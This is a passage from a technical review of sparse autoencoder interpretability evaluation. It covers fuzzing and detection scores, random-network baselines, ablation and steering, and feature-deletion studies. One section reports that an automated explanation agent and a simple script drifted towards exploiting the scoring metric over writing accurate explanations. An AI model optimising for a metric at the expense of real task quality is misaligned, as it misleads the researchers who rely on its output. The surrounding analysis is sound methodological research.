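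McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often features share a description, using 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

Singling out one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, and the remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The labels could all be true and still leave this ambiguity, because one description can fit several features.

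Part of the overlap is harmless. McCann pooled features from two models and many layers, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers. The labels also averaged only three words and left out some distinctions that annotators recorded in separate notes, such as "algebra contexts". But the 101 plural-noun features came from 18 locations in the two models, so some locations must have had several of them. Ten features at one location shared the label "she". McCann tested no machine-written explanations, which are often longer. These are expected to overlap at least as much, but that has not been tested.

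To measure the problem directly, McCann proposes a *discrimination score*:

1. For each feature, find the other features that are active on the most similar set of texts.
2. For each of these neighbours, collect pairs of texts. One text activates the feature but not the neighbour, and the other activates the neighbour but not the feature.
3. Give a scorer the original feature's explanation and ask how likely the feature is to be active on each text.
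4. Count how often the scorer gives the higher probability to the text that really activates the feature.

An explanation that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, no matter how high its fuzzing score is. McCann describes the procedure but reports no results.

A proposal that takes less work is to divide an explanation's detection score by the number of features with the same explanation. This seems too crude, because it would divide the score of every "plural nouns" feature by 101, even when the duplicates are in different models, and rewording the label to "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty.

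An explanation doesn't have to be unique to be informative. "Plural nouns" may tell a reader enough about a feature even if it also describes others. But under the strict activation claim, if two features are active on different text, a description that fits all the activating text of both is too broad for at least one of them. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues counts success on unseen positive and negative passages, which is what fuzzing normally measures, as moderate evidence for an explanation. Stronger evidence requires difficult negatives and a test of whether the explanation distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

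### Features from random networks

Even if an explanation passes these tests and correctly describes when its feature is active, the feature may reflect the structure of language more than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on language models with random weights.

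This baseline differs from the random autoencoder that scored 0.55, which was applied to a trained language model. Heap and colleagues instead trained the autoencoder on the internal states of a model that had learned little or nothing.

They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One version had the weights from before training. In a second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. In a third, they did the same but kept the trained vectors for individual tokens. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so a token had a different vector each time it appeared.

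For each autoencoder, they explained 100 features and ran fuzzing with Llama 3.1 70B. They reported the *AUROC*, the probability that the scorer ranks a random correctly marked passage above a random wrongly marked one. Chance level is 0.5, as with the ordinary fuzzing score. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control's scores stayed near chance.

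The control suggests why. Even a random network normally receives the word "cat" as the same vector each time, and its later layers preserve some of that consistency. An autoencoder can then learn a feature for "cat", and "the word cat" is a correct explanation of it. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Features in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

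The explanations for the random models may therefore be true, and their high scores deserved. But a high average score does not show that the autoencoder has found concepts the model learned in training. Heap and colleagues recommend treating these scores as useful but insufficient.

The overlap is not universal. Random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random weights in a one-layer model. But the gap narrowed as the models grew, which is a problem for using average fuzzing scores on large models.

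*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values. A second, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. A third fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine which text activates each feature.

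The paper's main result is an interpretability score of 0.87 for the random baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. GPT-4o mini read up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a feature, wrote an explanation, and then judged whether each of 100 unmarked sequences activated the feature. This is a form of detection, so the scores don't transfer directly to fuzzing.

For one type of autoencoder, the soft-frozen baseline averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training. This baseline kept decoder directions near random but left the encoder free to learn. The score depends only on when features are active, so near-random decoder directions need not lower it.

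The directions could also change, but Korznikov and colleagues required each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. They calculate that a random starting direction has almost no chance of being this close to any particular meaningful direction. But a direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one, so it could partly align with something meaningful.

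Freezing the encoder is a harder test for the interpretability score, and the score did fall, with only about 30% of the features above 0.7. That is still a high share for activation patterns fixed at random, so a few impressive features are weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything. This result does not show that a trained encoder adds nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

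### Scoring the feature without an explanation

A fuzzing score depends on the feature as well as the explanation and the scorer, because some features have no simple pattern to describe. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tried to isolate the feature's contribution with a task called *intruder detection*.

The judge, a person or a language model, sees five short passages and no explanation. Four activate the feature, and their active tokens are marked. The fifth, the intruder, does not activate it and has random tokens marked. The judge has to find the intruder, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. On 105 features from autoencoders trained on the small model SmolLM2, the two researchers, acting as judges, averaged 64%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy had a rank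 correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

Fuzzing scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.48 for detection scores. This is good evidence that fuzzing picks out features whose activating passages visibly belong together. Some of the agreement may arise because both tasks involve telling meaningful marks from random ones.

The result doesn't show that fuzzing gives the best explanation of a given feature the highest score. Fuzzing could rank clear features above confusing ones perfectly and still score a worse explanation of each feature above a better one. The human grades in Paulo and colleagues' study don't show this either, because they compare explanations of different features.

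An explanation can also get a high fuzzing score without describing how the text changes as the activation grows, because fuzzing doesn't test for differences in activation strength. Paulo and Belrose tested for such changes by modifying intruder detection so that all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time. If most features had a single meaning and were simply on or off, the result should have been close to 20%, the rate for random guessing.

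### A manual audit

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who built the agent that revises explanations using scores, also checked by hand the explanations that the standard Delphi pipeline wrote for the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. They required an explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, be brief, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. They faulted 19 of the 50, or 38%:

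- 7 did not fit the activating text well enough, usually because they were too broad or too narrow.
- 7 described the input text although the feature appeared to be an output feature.
- 2 were factually wrong. One described "short substrings" when the feature was active on tokens ending in "u".
- 3 were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for a pattern that the researchers described in 14.

Only the first and third groups, 9 of 50 (18%), clearly concern when the feature is active, so the 38% figure is not an error rate for the activation claim. The explanations of output features may predict activations well but omit what the feature does. The sample is also small, and the researchers applied their own standards.

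The human experts' low scores in the same project are more troubling for fuzzing. Their explanations of 27 features averaged 58.9%, while Delphi's averaged 78.8%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better because the experts wrote them to meet all five requirements.

For one feature, Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far". The human explanation, which also covered "thus far" and the "to" in "to date", scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's scored 97.5%. The extra cases may be real but too rare to help much in the test, and the more complicated wording gives the scorer more chances to make mistakes. For another feature, a human explanation about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 26.5% on fuzzing. That is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so the scorer was probably applying the explanation consistently but in the wrong way.

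In defence of fuzzing, an explanation that a capable language model can't apply is arguably not a very good one, particularly if other language models are going to use it. The experts' explanations may also have been worse than the researchers thought, since no independent judge compared them. But Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and their agent. They concluded that all their approaches drifted towards exploiting the score.

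The agent could steer the model to find out what a feature does to the output, but it rarely did so because the results did not improve its detection or fuzzing scores. A human expert had found that one feature predicts a next token related to applications. That explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%.

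## What do ablation and steering do, and what can each show?

Fuzzing does not change the model under study. Researchers edit the model's internal state h partway through a run to test whether its output depends on a feature, or what text the feature causes it to produce. The later layers continue from the edited state, and researchers compare the output with that of an ordinary run.

### Four ways to edit the state

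The usual edits all move h along the feature's decoder direction d and differ only in how far. In the table, f is the feature's activation at the token.

| Edit | Edited state | Change where f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | h − f d | None |
| Mean-ablation, with average activation m | h + (m − f) d | Adds m d |
| Clamping to a chosen value c | h + (c − f) d | Adds c d |
| Steering with strength α | h + α d | Adds α d |

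Zero-ablation and mean-ablation are special cases of clamping that fix the activation at zero or at its average over some reference text. For a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, the average over all tokens is close to zero, so the two edits are nearly the same. In an early and well-known use of clamping, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic fixed features of Claude 3 Sonnet, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, at high values.

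Steering adds the same amount whatever the feature's current activation. If f is 3, steering with α = 10 is like raising the activation to 13, while clamping to 10 adds only 7. Steering with a negative α also differs from ablation, because it can subtract more than the feature contributes. With f = 3 and α = −10, the effect is like setting the activation to −7, though the autoencoder never produces negative activations.

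The size of an edit depends on the length of d as well as on c or α. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the same coefficient can therefore produce edits of different sizes in two autoencoders. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction, which gives the distance that h moves.

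### Why the reconstruction error stays in

Zero-ablation sets one feature's activation to zero and leaves the rest of the earlier decomposition of h in place. Because this keeps the reconstruction error e, the result is h − f d. If a researcher instead replaces h with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that feature, the result is h − f d − e, and any change in the output combines the effects of removing the feature and removing the error.

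In the earlier "were forced to retreat" example, the logit of "from" was 4.3, with the going-back feature contributing 3.5 and the error contributing −0.05. Subtracting only the feature lowers the logit to 0.8. Dropping the error as well gives 0.85, a negligible difference for such a large effect. But if a feature contributed only 0.02, removing it together with the error would raise the logit by 0.03, so the feature would appear to work against "from".

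One check is to run the edit without changing any feature activations. If the reconstruction error is kept, this returns h exactly. If the error is dropped, the model's output can change even though no feature was altered.

### What to measure

The simplest readout is the logit or log probability of one chosen token, measured before and after the edit. The sign of the change shows whether the feature was promoting or suppressing that token, but the researcher has to choose which token to measure. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) study features that respond to one word and its variants. At positions where the feature is active, they record the logit of the token that activates it most. For the apostrophe feature described earlier, this readout would track the logit of another apostrophe and could miss the larger drop for "s".

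The KL divergence between the two predictions covers the whole vocabulary, so nobody has to guess which token to measure. But it is never negative, so it does not distinguish helping from hindering, and it does not show which tokens' probabilities changed.

Generated text is easier to compare with an explanation, and it shows how an effect builds up as the model feeds each new token back into its input. But it takes more work to grade, because a person or a language model has to judge how the edit changed the text. Researchers also need unedited passages for comparison, since sampling can give different text from the same prompt even without an edit.

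### A worked ablation

As an invented example, suppose a feature has activation 3 at the last word of a prompt, and zero-ablating it lowers the target token's logit from 7.2 to 6.7, an effect of −0.5. If no other logit changes, the token's probability relative to any other token's is multiplied by about 0.61, so a probability of 0.40 would fall to 0.29. The KL divergence would be about 0.03 whether the logit fell or rose by 0.5.

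Removing any feature of this size might disturb the prediction a little, so the test needs a *matched control*, another feature of similar activation size that receives the same intervention. If ablating the control lowers the logit by only 0.1, the size of the edit probably doesn't explain most of the 0.5 drop.

A single control feature could be unusual, so a real study needs many. Cho and colleagues pick each control at random from the same autoencoder's other features, but its average activation when active must be within a factor of two of the tested feature's. They average the effect over all positions where a feature is active and exclude features with fewer than five such positions. The match is imperfect because the control is active on different text, where predictions may be easier or harder to disturb.

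Running the model again for every feature is expensive when there are thousands of them. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them from one backward pass per prompt, which computes how quickly the target logit L changes as each entry of h changes. The estimated effect of zero-ablation at a token is

$$\Delta L \approx -f\,(d \cdot \nabla L)$$

The dot product $d \cdot \nabla L$ is the slope of the logit along the feature's direction. If the slope is 0.15, the estimate is −3 × 0.15 = −0.45, close to the true effect of −0.5. The estimate is slightly off because the slope changes between h and h − 3d, and the gradient gives the slope only at h. If the feature is active at several tokens, the total estimate is the sum of the estimates at each one.

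Guo and colleagues tested gradient estimates of how ablating or steering a feature changes the log-probability of the correct answer in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. For steering, the estimates were almost exact for small steps and still nearly always had the right sign when the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's magnitude. Gradients are therefore useful for choosing which features to ablate, but they can't replace a test of strong steering.

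One of their examples also shows that a larger edit need not have a larger effect. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that selects features from their activations ranked one feature first, but ablating it barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd was an edit only a quarter as large, yet it raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had apparently been suppressing the correct answer. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

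### What an ablation result supports

The drop of 0.5 in the worked example supports the use claim for that prompt and token. With the rest of the state in place, the feature raised the target's logit. The feature may still be unnecessary on other prompts.

The drop also doesn't show that the explanation is right, because a feature can carry more information than its explanation mentions. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss *absorption*, in which a specialised feature also carries a more general property. For example, a feature for London might also carry the information that London is a capital city. Ablating it could then harm predictions about capitals, which nobody would expect from the explanation "London". A separate feature for capital cities might be inactive on "London", so ablating it there would change nothing, even though the model has the information and may be using it.

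An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Other features may carry the same information, since autoencoders often split one concept across several features. Suppose two features each contribute 3 units of evidence that a subject is plural, and a later layer adds the total to the logit of "are", up to a limit of 3. Ablating either feature alone leaves 3 units, so the logit stays the same, but ablating both lowers it by 3. The gradient estimate for each feature is also zero, because a small change to the total of 6 still leaves it above the limit.

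The model may also get the same information from another token, or later layers may compensate for the loss by changing their contributions, an effect called *self-repair*. Self-repair differs from redundancy because the later layers change in response to the loss instead of using a copy that was already there.

Cho and colleagues try to detect redundancy within a layer. They use the logit lens to read a prediction from the state immediately after the ablation, then find the target token's rank in that prediction. If the average rank is at most twice its previous value, they count this as *recovery*. No later layer has run at that point to restore the prediction, so despite the name, a high recovery rate suggests that the rest of the state already favoured the token. To look for later effects, they also apply the logit lens to subsequent layers.

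An ablation with no effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature. Ablating several similar features together is a better test, but it removes more of the state, so the controls must also be groups of features.

### The case for steering

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the features that distinguish a chatbot's default assistant persona from the characters it plays, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They chose steering over ablation, arguing that removing one feature makes it look less important than it is if other features or tokens carry the same information. Steering avoids this problem because it adds a signal, which can have an effect despite the redundancy. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew to be associated with it.

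The check does not show which test was right. If steering had linked the features to those behaviours, the ablation results might mean that the features can cause the behaviours but aren't necessary for them. The argument for steering is stronger when testing the effect claim, which is about what happens when someone turns the feature up.

Steering also has the advantage of working in both directions. Some features made text more literary when Danilov and colleagues added them. Subtracting the same features made role-played characters talk like the assistant. Ablation would not have revealed this where the features were inactive, because there would have been nothing to remove.

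For each feature, the researchers added or subtracted twice its highest activation in their data along its decoder direction at every token. They used 12 prompts, four about the assistant itself, four for role-play and four for stories. They generated three outputs per prompt in each direction, 72 in total. A language model compared these with 36 unsteered outputs and described the changes. They then grouped the steered outputs by prompt type and direction, giving six groups of 12, and kept a feature only if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 outputs showed its effect.

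Danilov and colleagues tested this filter by steering with 50 random directions in each of three layers, at strengths typical of the real features. The share of random directions that passed was 72% in the early layer, 60% in the middle layer and 40% in the late layer. A consistent change in the text is therefore weak evidence that a feature does anything special. A researcher who tested only real features could easily mistake a general effect of strong steering for the feature's particular function.

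The random directions and the real features caused different kinds of changes. Of the random directions that passed, 69–85% had no clear effect across most groups, compared with 21–26% of the real features. None of the random directions made characters behave like the assistant, as some real features did. This comparison favours the real features somewhat, because they had already passed several filters based on when they were active. But it shows that a claim about a feature's effect needs evidence that the text changed in the way the explanation predicts.

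Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering takes the model outside its normal range of internal states. They chose a high steering strength because it made the effects easy to read. They therefore interpret the direction and consistency of an effect and draw no conclusions about how it depends on strength.

### A working edit that uses the wrong route

Even a clear and specific steering effect does not show that the model normally works that way. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' toy model, described earlier, the states for texts A and B are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the output is the sum of the second and third entries.

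Now suppose a feature has the direction

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1, 0)$$

and its activation is the dot product of v with the state. The activation is √2 on A and zero on B. "Text like A" would be a good explanation by the standards of fuzzing. Steering B with strength √2 adds (1, 1, 0), the edit that gave B the same output as A while bypassing the third entry. The feature therefore seems to pass both tests, although it gets its information from the first entry and its effect from the second.

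Ablation gives the same misleading result. Subtracting √2 v from the state for A leaves (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The output fell only because the subtraction pushed the second entry to −1, a value it takes on neither text, so the drop does not prove that the model needs the feature. A drop after ablation is evidence about the edited state, and it supports a conclusion about the ordinary run only if the edit did not create a new route to the output.

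Testing the two entries separately shows the problem. Adding (1, 0, 0) to the state for B changes nothing. Adding (0, 1, 0) changes the output, but the second entry never varies between the texts. In a real model, nobody knows in advance how to split a decoder direction this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues adapted the example from an argument by Makelov and colleagues and do not claim that every trained autoencoder has such features.

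### States the model never reaches

The edits in the toy model produced states that neither text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often shift states in real models away from their natural distribution too. Even replacing a state with an autoencoder's reconstruction did this, which is another reason to keep the error term.

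Even an edit that uses only ordinary values can produce an unusual state. Suppose all natural states lie in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Similarly, zero is a normal activation for almost any feature, but the model may never produce a state for "retreat" in which the going-back feature is zero and everything else is unchanged.

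Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it does not affect later computation, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden route or changes behaviour in a way the test does not reveal. An edit that activates a hidden route may be acceptable to someone who only wants the model to write about bridges, but it can mislead someone studying how the model normally works.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can recognise the misleading cases. They added hidden routes to four language models and kept them inactive on every test prompt. They then intervened on the models' states and checked which successful interventions failed when they switched the hidden routes off. The interventions copied or shifted parts of the state and did not use autoencoder features.

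The distance between an edited state and the nearest natural one was a poor way to detect edits that succeeded through hidden routes. On a task with "he" and "she", its AUROC was only 0.21–0.46, where 0.5 is chance, because these misleading edits tended to be closer to natural states than the others.

In the original models, Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in GPT-2 and Pythia, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons when they trained a direction to change the model's answers but excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures do not rule out other hidden routes.

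Training a direction to produce a chosen output seems particularly likely to find these routes. Autoencoders are normally trained to reconstruct states, so their features may be less prone to this problem. But a researcher who steers with thousands of features and keeps those with the desired effect is also selecting by output, and could pick up some of the same misleading cases.

Researchers can reduce the risk by clamping a feature to values that it takes on real text, and by trying several strengths to see whether an effect appears only at extreme ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes steering along the curved surface on which natural states lie, instead of in a straight line. However, the edit is then generally not a multiple of one decoder direction, so its result is weaker evidence about any single feature.

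## Do models rely on the features that sparse autoencoders find?

Testing whether a model relies on each of thousands of features is easier when it is clear what each one should affect. Cho and colleagues therefore studied *single-token features*, which respond to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". If a model relies on such a feature, deleting it should at least change the model's prediction for that word.

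### Deleting single-token features

They first looked for these features by the text that activates them, but this method found almost none in the autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. For the ablations, they selected features from the decoder directions alone:

1. Compare a feature's direction with the vector that represents each token at the model's input. The token with the highest cosine similarity is the feature's target.
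2. Compute the gap between the highest and second-highest similarities, as a share of the highest. Similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a gap of 0.5.
3. Keep the feature if its gap is in the top 1% for its layer and its highest similarity is above 0.2.

They then zero-ablated each selected feature wherever it was active in 4,096 short passages of web text and compared the change in the target's logit with the change for matched controls. They ran one test for each layer of each combination of model and autoencoder family. In 178 of the 208 tests, the target's logit fell significantly more than for the controls.

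In the table, GemmaScope is Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models, and LlamaScope is a similar collection for Llama. The BatchTopK autoencoders come from the open-source community.

| Model | Autoencoders | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Recovery |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
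| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Most of these effects are tiny. A drop of 0.002 makes a token about 0.2% less likely relative to any other token. The typical drop is substantial only in Llama 3.1 8B, at about 31%. The averages are higher because a minority of features have large effects. Ablation moved the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the features for numbers and digits, 38% of those for function words and 13% of those for content nouns, which made up about half of the features. Cho and colleagues call the features causally necessary, but that seems too strong for most of them.

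The features may still be useful despite the small drops. As with the apostrophe feature, this readout would miss an effect on the next word, such as "Bridge" after "Manhattan".

The comparison with control features was also a weak test. Cho and colleagues measured the controls at the tested feature's positions, on the tested feature's target token. Control features are usually inactive at those positions, and zero-ablating an inactive feature subtracts nothing. The median change for controls was between 0 and −0.0012 in every row of the table, so a very small but consistent drop could be significant.

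### Does the selection guarantee the result?

Choosing features by their similarity to a token may make the drop likely in advance. Many models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to compute logits. In such a model, if u is the target's vector and f is the feature's activation, removing the feature changes the target's logit directly by

$$-f\,(d \cdot u)$$

This number, which ignores the rescaling before the logits, is negative for every selected feature because the selection requires d and u to point in similar directions. Unless later layers counteract this effect, the logit falls whether or not the model uses the feature in any other way.

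To test this, Cho and colleagues looked for controls that were just as similar to the target token but did not count as single-token features, and found very few. In Gemma 2 2B, the median feature had at most two controls within 0.02 of its own similarity, and in the four Llama layers they examined, it had none. The 315 such controls they found across five layers of Gemma 2 2B had a median change of almost exactly zero, compared with −0.0032 for the single-token features. This is evidence against the objection, provided that the controls were active at the positions where the researchers ablated them.

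They also compared each feature with the five most similar controls available, however large the difference in similarity. The single-token features had significantly larger drops than the controls in eight of nine layers. At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the average drop was 0.475 for single-token features and 0.035 for the controls.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was less clear. At layer 1, the averages were 1.91 and 1.32, and across the four layers the controls produced 35% to 69% of the single-token effect. The controls' similarity to the target was typically 0.51 lower, so better-matched controls might have produced even more of the effect. The selection therefore doesn't seem to explain the large drops in Gemma's late layers, but it could explain much of the result in Llama, the only model where the typical drop is large.

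### Early and late layers

In Gemma 2 2B, the average drop with GemmaScope features was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. With BatchTopK features, the averages were 0.006 and 0.182. One would expect this increase if later layers can compensate for an early deletion by rewriting the state or recovering the information from elsewhere. A late deletion leaves few layers to do this, so it changes the logits almost directly.

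In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the average drop was largest at layer 1, at 1.83, and was only 0.28 by layer 29. A feature in an early layer can therefore strongly affect the final output, at least with the autoencoders used for this model.

Cho and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how much a deletion disturbed later layers. In the two smaller Gemma models, deletions in the first quarter of the layers caused 4–16 times as much total disruption as deletions in the last quarter. They conclude that early features support later computation, while late features shape the output. However, deletions in early layers have more later layers to disturb. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, and a layer in the last quarter has two or three. If the total is a sum over later layers, this alone could explain most of the difference.

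### Families of autoencoders

The table's recovery column shows how often the target token's rank number no more than doubled immediately after the deletion. For a token ranked 40th, a fall to 70th counts as recovery, but a fall to 100th does not. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features, with 96–98% recovery, are locally redundant, while GemmaScope features on Gemma 2, with 62–71%, are more often irreplaceable.

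Cho and colleagues write in their abstract that this contrast holds on the same base model, but they tested GemmaScope only on Gemma models and LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B. The two setups also differ in tokenizer, training data, number of features and training recipe, and the LlamaScope autoencoders were converted after training in a way that altered their activations. In their discussion, they acknowledge these confounds and rely more on comparisons within one model. Gemma 3 1B is a further exception, since GemmaScope features had 91% recovery on that model.

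Oddly, the features in Llama 3.1 8B also combined the highest recovery in the table with the largest drops in the final logit. If other features had made up for the loss, the final logit should not have fallen so much. This may be because the logit lens works poorly on Llama's middle layers. If a token already ranks in the lower half of the vocabulary, its rank cannot double, so it counts as recovered whatever the deletion does.

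The difference in recovery almost disappears within one model. Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of GemmaScope and BatchTopK features that had the same target token at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B or Gemma 3 1B. Recovery was 66% for GemmaScope and 68% for BatchTopK. Deletions lowered the target's rank by an average of 196 places for GemmaScope and 278 for BatchTopK. The gap was much larger for some tokens. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the GemmaScope feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38, while deleting the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72.

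One possible cause is the rule that determines which features are active. A *TopK* autoencoder keeps the k largest activations at each token, and BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of tokens. A *JumpReLU* autoencoder, the type used in GemmaScope, instead gives each feature its own threshold. When Cho and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders of the same width at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU features had the larger effect on rank, 311 places compared with 200. This is the opposite of what we would expect if features mattered more when they had to compete to be active, as the BatchTopK result might suggest. The activation rule therefore can't explain the family differences by itself, although this comparison covered only 142 tokens and the evidence for a difference was fairly weak.

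The apparent importance of features may also depend on how many the person training the autoencoder allows to be active. With TopK autoencoders at that layer, the average drop in the target's logit was 0.152 when 25 features could be active and about a quarter of that, 0.036, when 100 could, with intermediate settings in between. A likely reason is that each feature carries more of the state when fewer are active. JumpReLU autoencoders showed no such trend, with drops of about 0.04 throughout.

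### A matching direction on an inactive feature

Even if a decoder direction is exactly right, ablating the feature has no effect when the encoder never activates it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, demonstrated this in a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses an input x of 32 numbers into a state h of only eight, and then tries to rebuild the input:

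$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is the direction for one of the 32 true features. On average, 95% of the input numbers are zero, and training gives more weight to some features than to others. The model learned to represent 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10.

Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 features on the eight-number states. Bal matched each true feature to the autoencoder feature with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a recovery. Bal then presented each true feature alone, 500 times at different strengths, and ablated its match. The measure of success was *specificity*, the drop in the corresponding output divided by the average change in the others.

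One autoencoder allowed four active features, and the other, which was deliberately poor, allowed 13. In the poor one, 17 of the 22 true features had matches that were never active when the true feature was present, so ablating those matches changed nothing. In the abstract, Bal describes this 77% as a share of successful recoveries, but only one of the 17 matches had a similarity above 0.90. A later run with stricter control over the computation gives a fairer estimate. In that run, three of 18 successful recoveries were inactive in the poor autoencoder (17%), and two of 22 were inactive in the good one (9%).

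Those five failures all occurred because the toy model saves space by giving some pairs of features opposite directions, and the autoencoder learns one direction for both. For example, true features 1 and 8 point almost exactly opposite ways, and the same autoencoder feature was the best match for each. It was active whenever feature 1 was present, and ablating it had a specificity of 535. When feature 8 was present, the state lay on the negative side of the direction, and the encoder sets negative values to zero, so the autoencoder feature was never active then, despite a similarity of 0.9997 when the sign is ignored.

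Steering still worked, as adding a negative multiple of the direction raised the output for feature 8 with a specificity of 310. The toy model clearly relies on this direction to represent feature 8, but ablation couldn't reveal this because there was nothing in the autoencoder to remove.

Whether these cases should count as matches is debatable, since a similarity measure that kept the sign would reject all five. They show why researchers should check that a feature is active on the relevant inputs before concluding that the model doesn't rely on it.

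Bal also tried the method on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The true directions in a real model are unknown, so Bal used the difference between the average states for the two kinds of prompt and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Seven matches passed, and one of them was never active. With so few cases, the true share of matches that are never active could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%. Ablation was much less precise than in the toy model, with a median specificity of 1.6. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so some estimated directions may have reflected something other than the concept.

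### Deleting the counterpart from another seed

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer with the same data and settings can differ because training starts from random numbers determined by a *seed*. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether ablating a feature has the same effect as ablating its counterpart from another seed. The study used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two image encoders that turn each patch of an image into a vector.

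For each setting, Li trained five autoencoders and sampled 128 features from each. A one-to-one matching of decoder directions gave every sampled feature a counterpart in each of the other four autoencoders, for a total of 2,560 pairs. Li ablated the two members of a pair separately and compared how the encoder's output changed on 500 new images. If δ is the change from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

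$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with both sums taken over all images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A counterpart whose ablation changes the output in exactly the same way but only half as much just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features in each autoencoder | Pairs that passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
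| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

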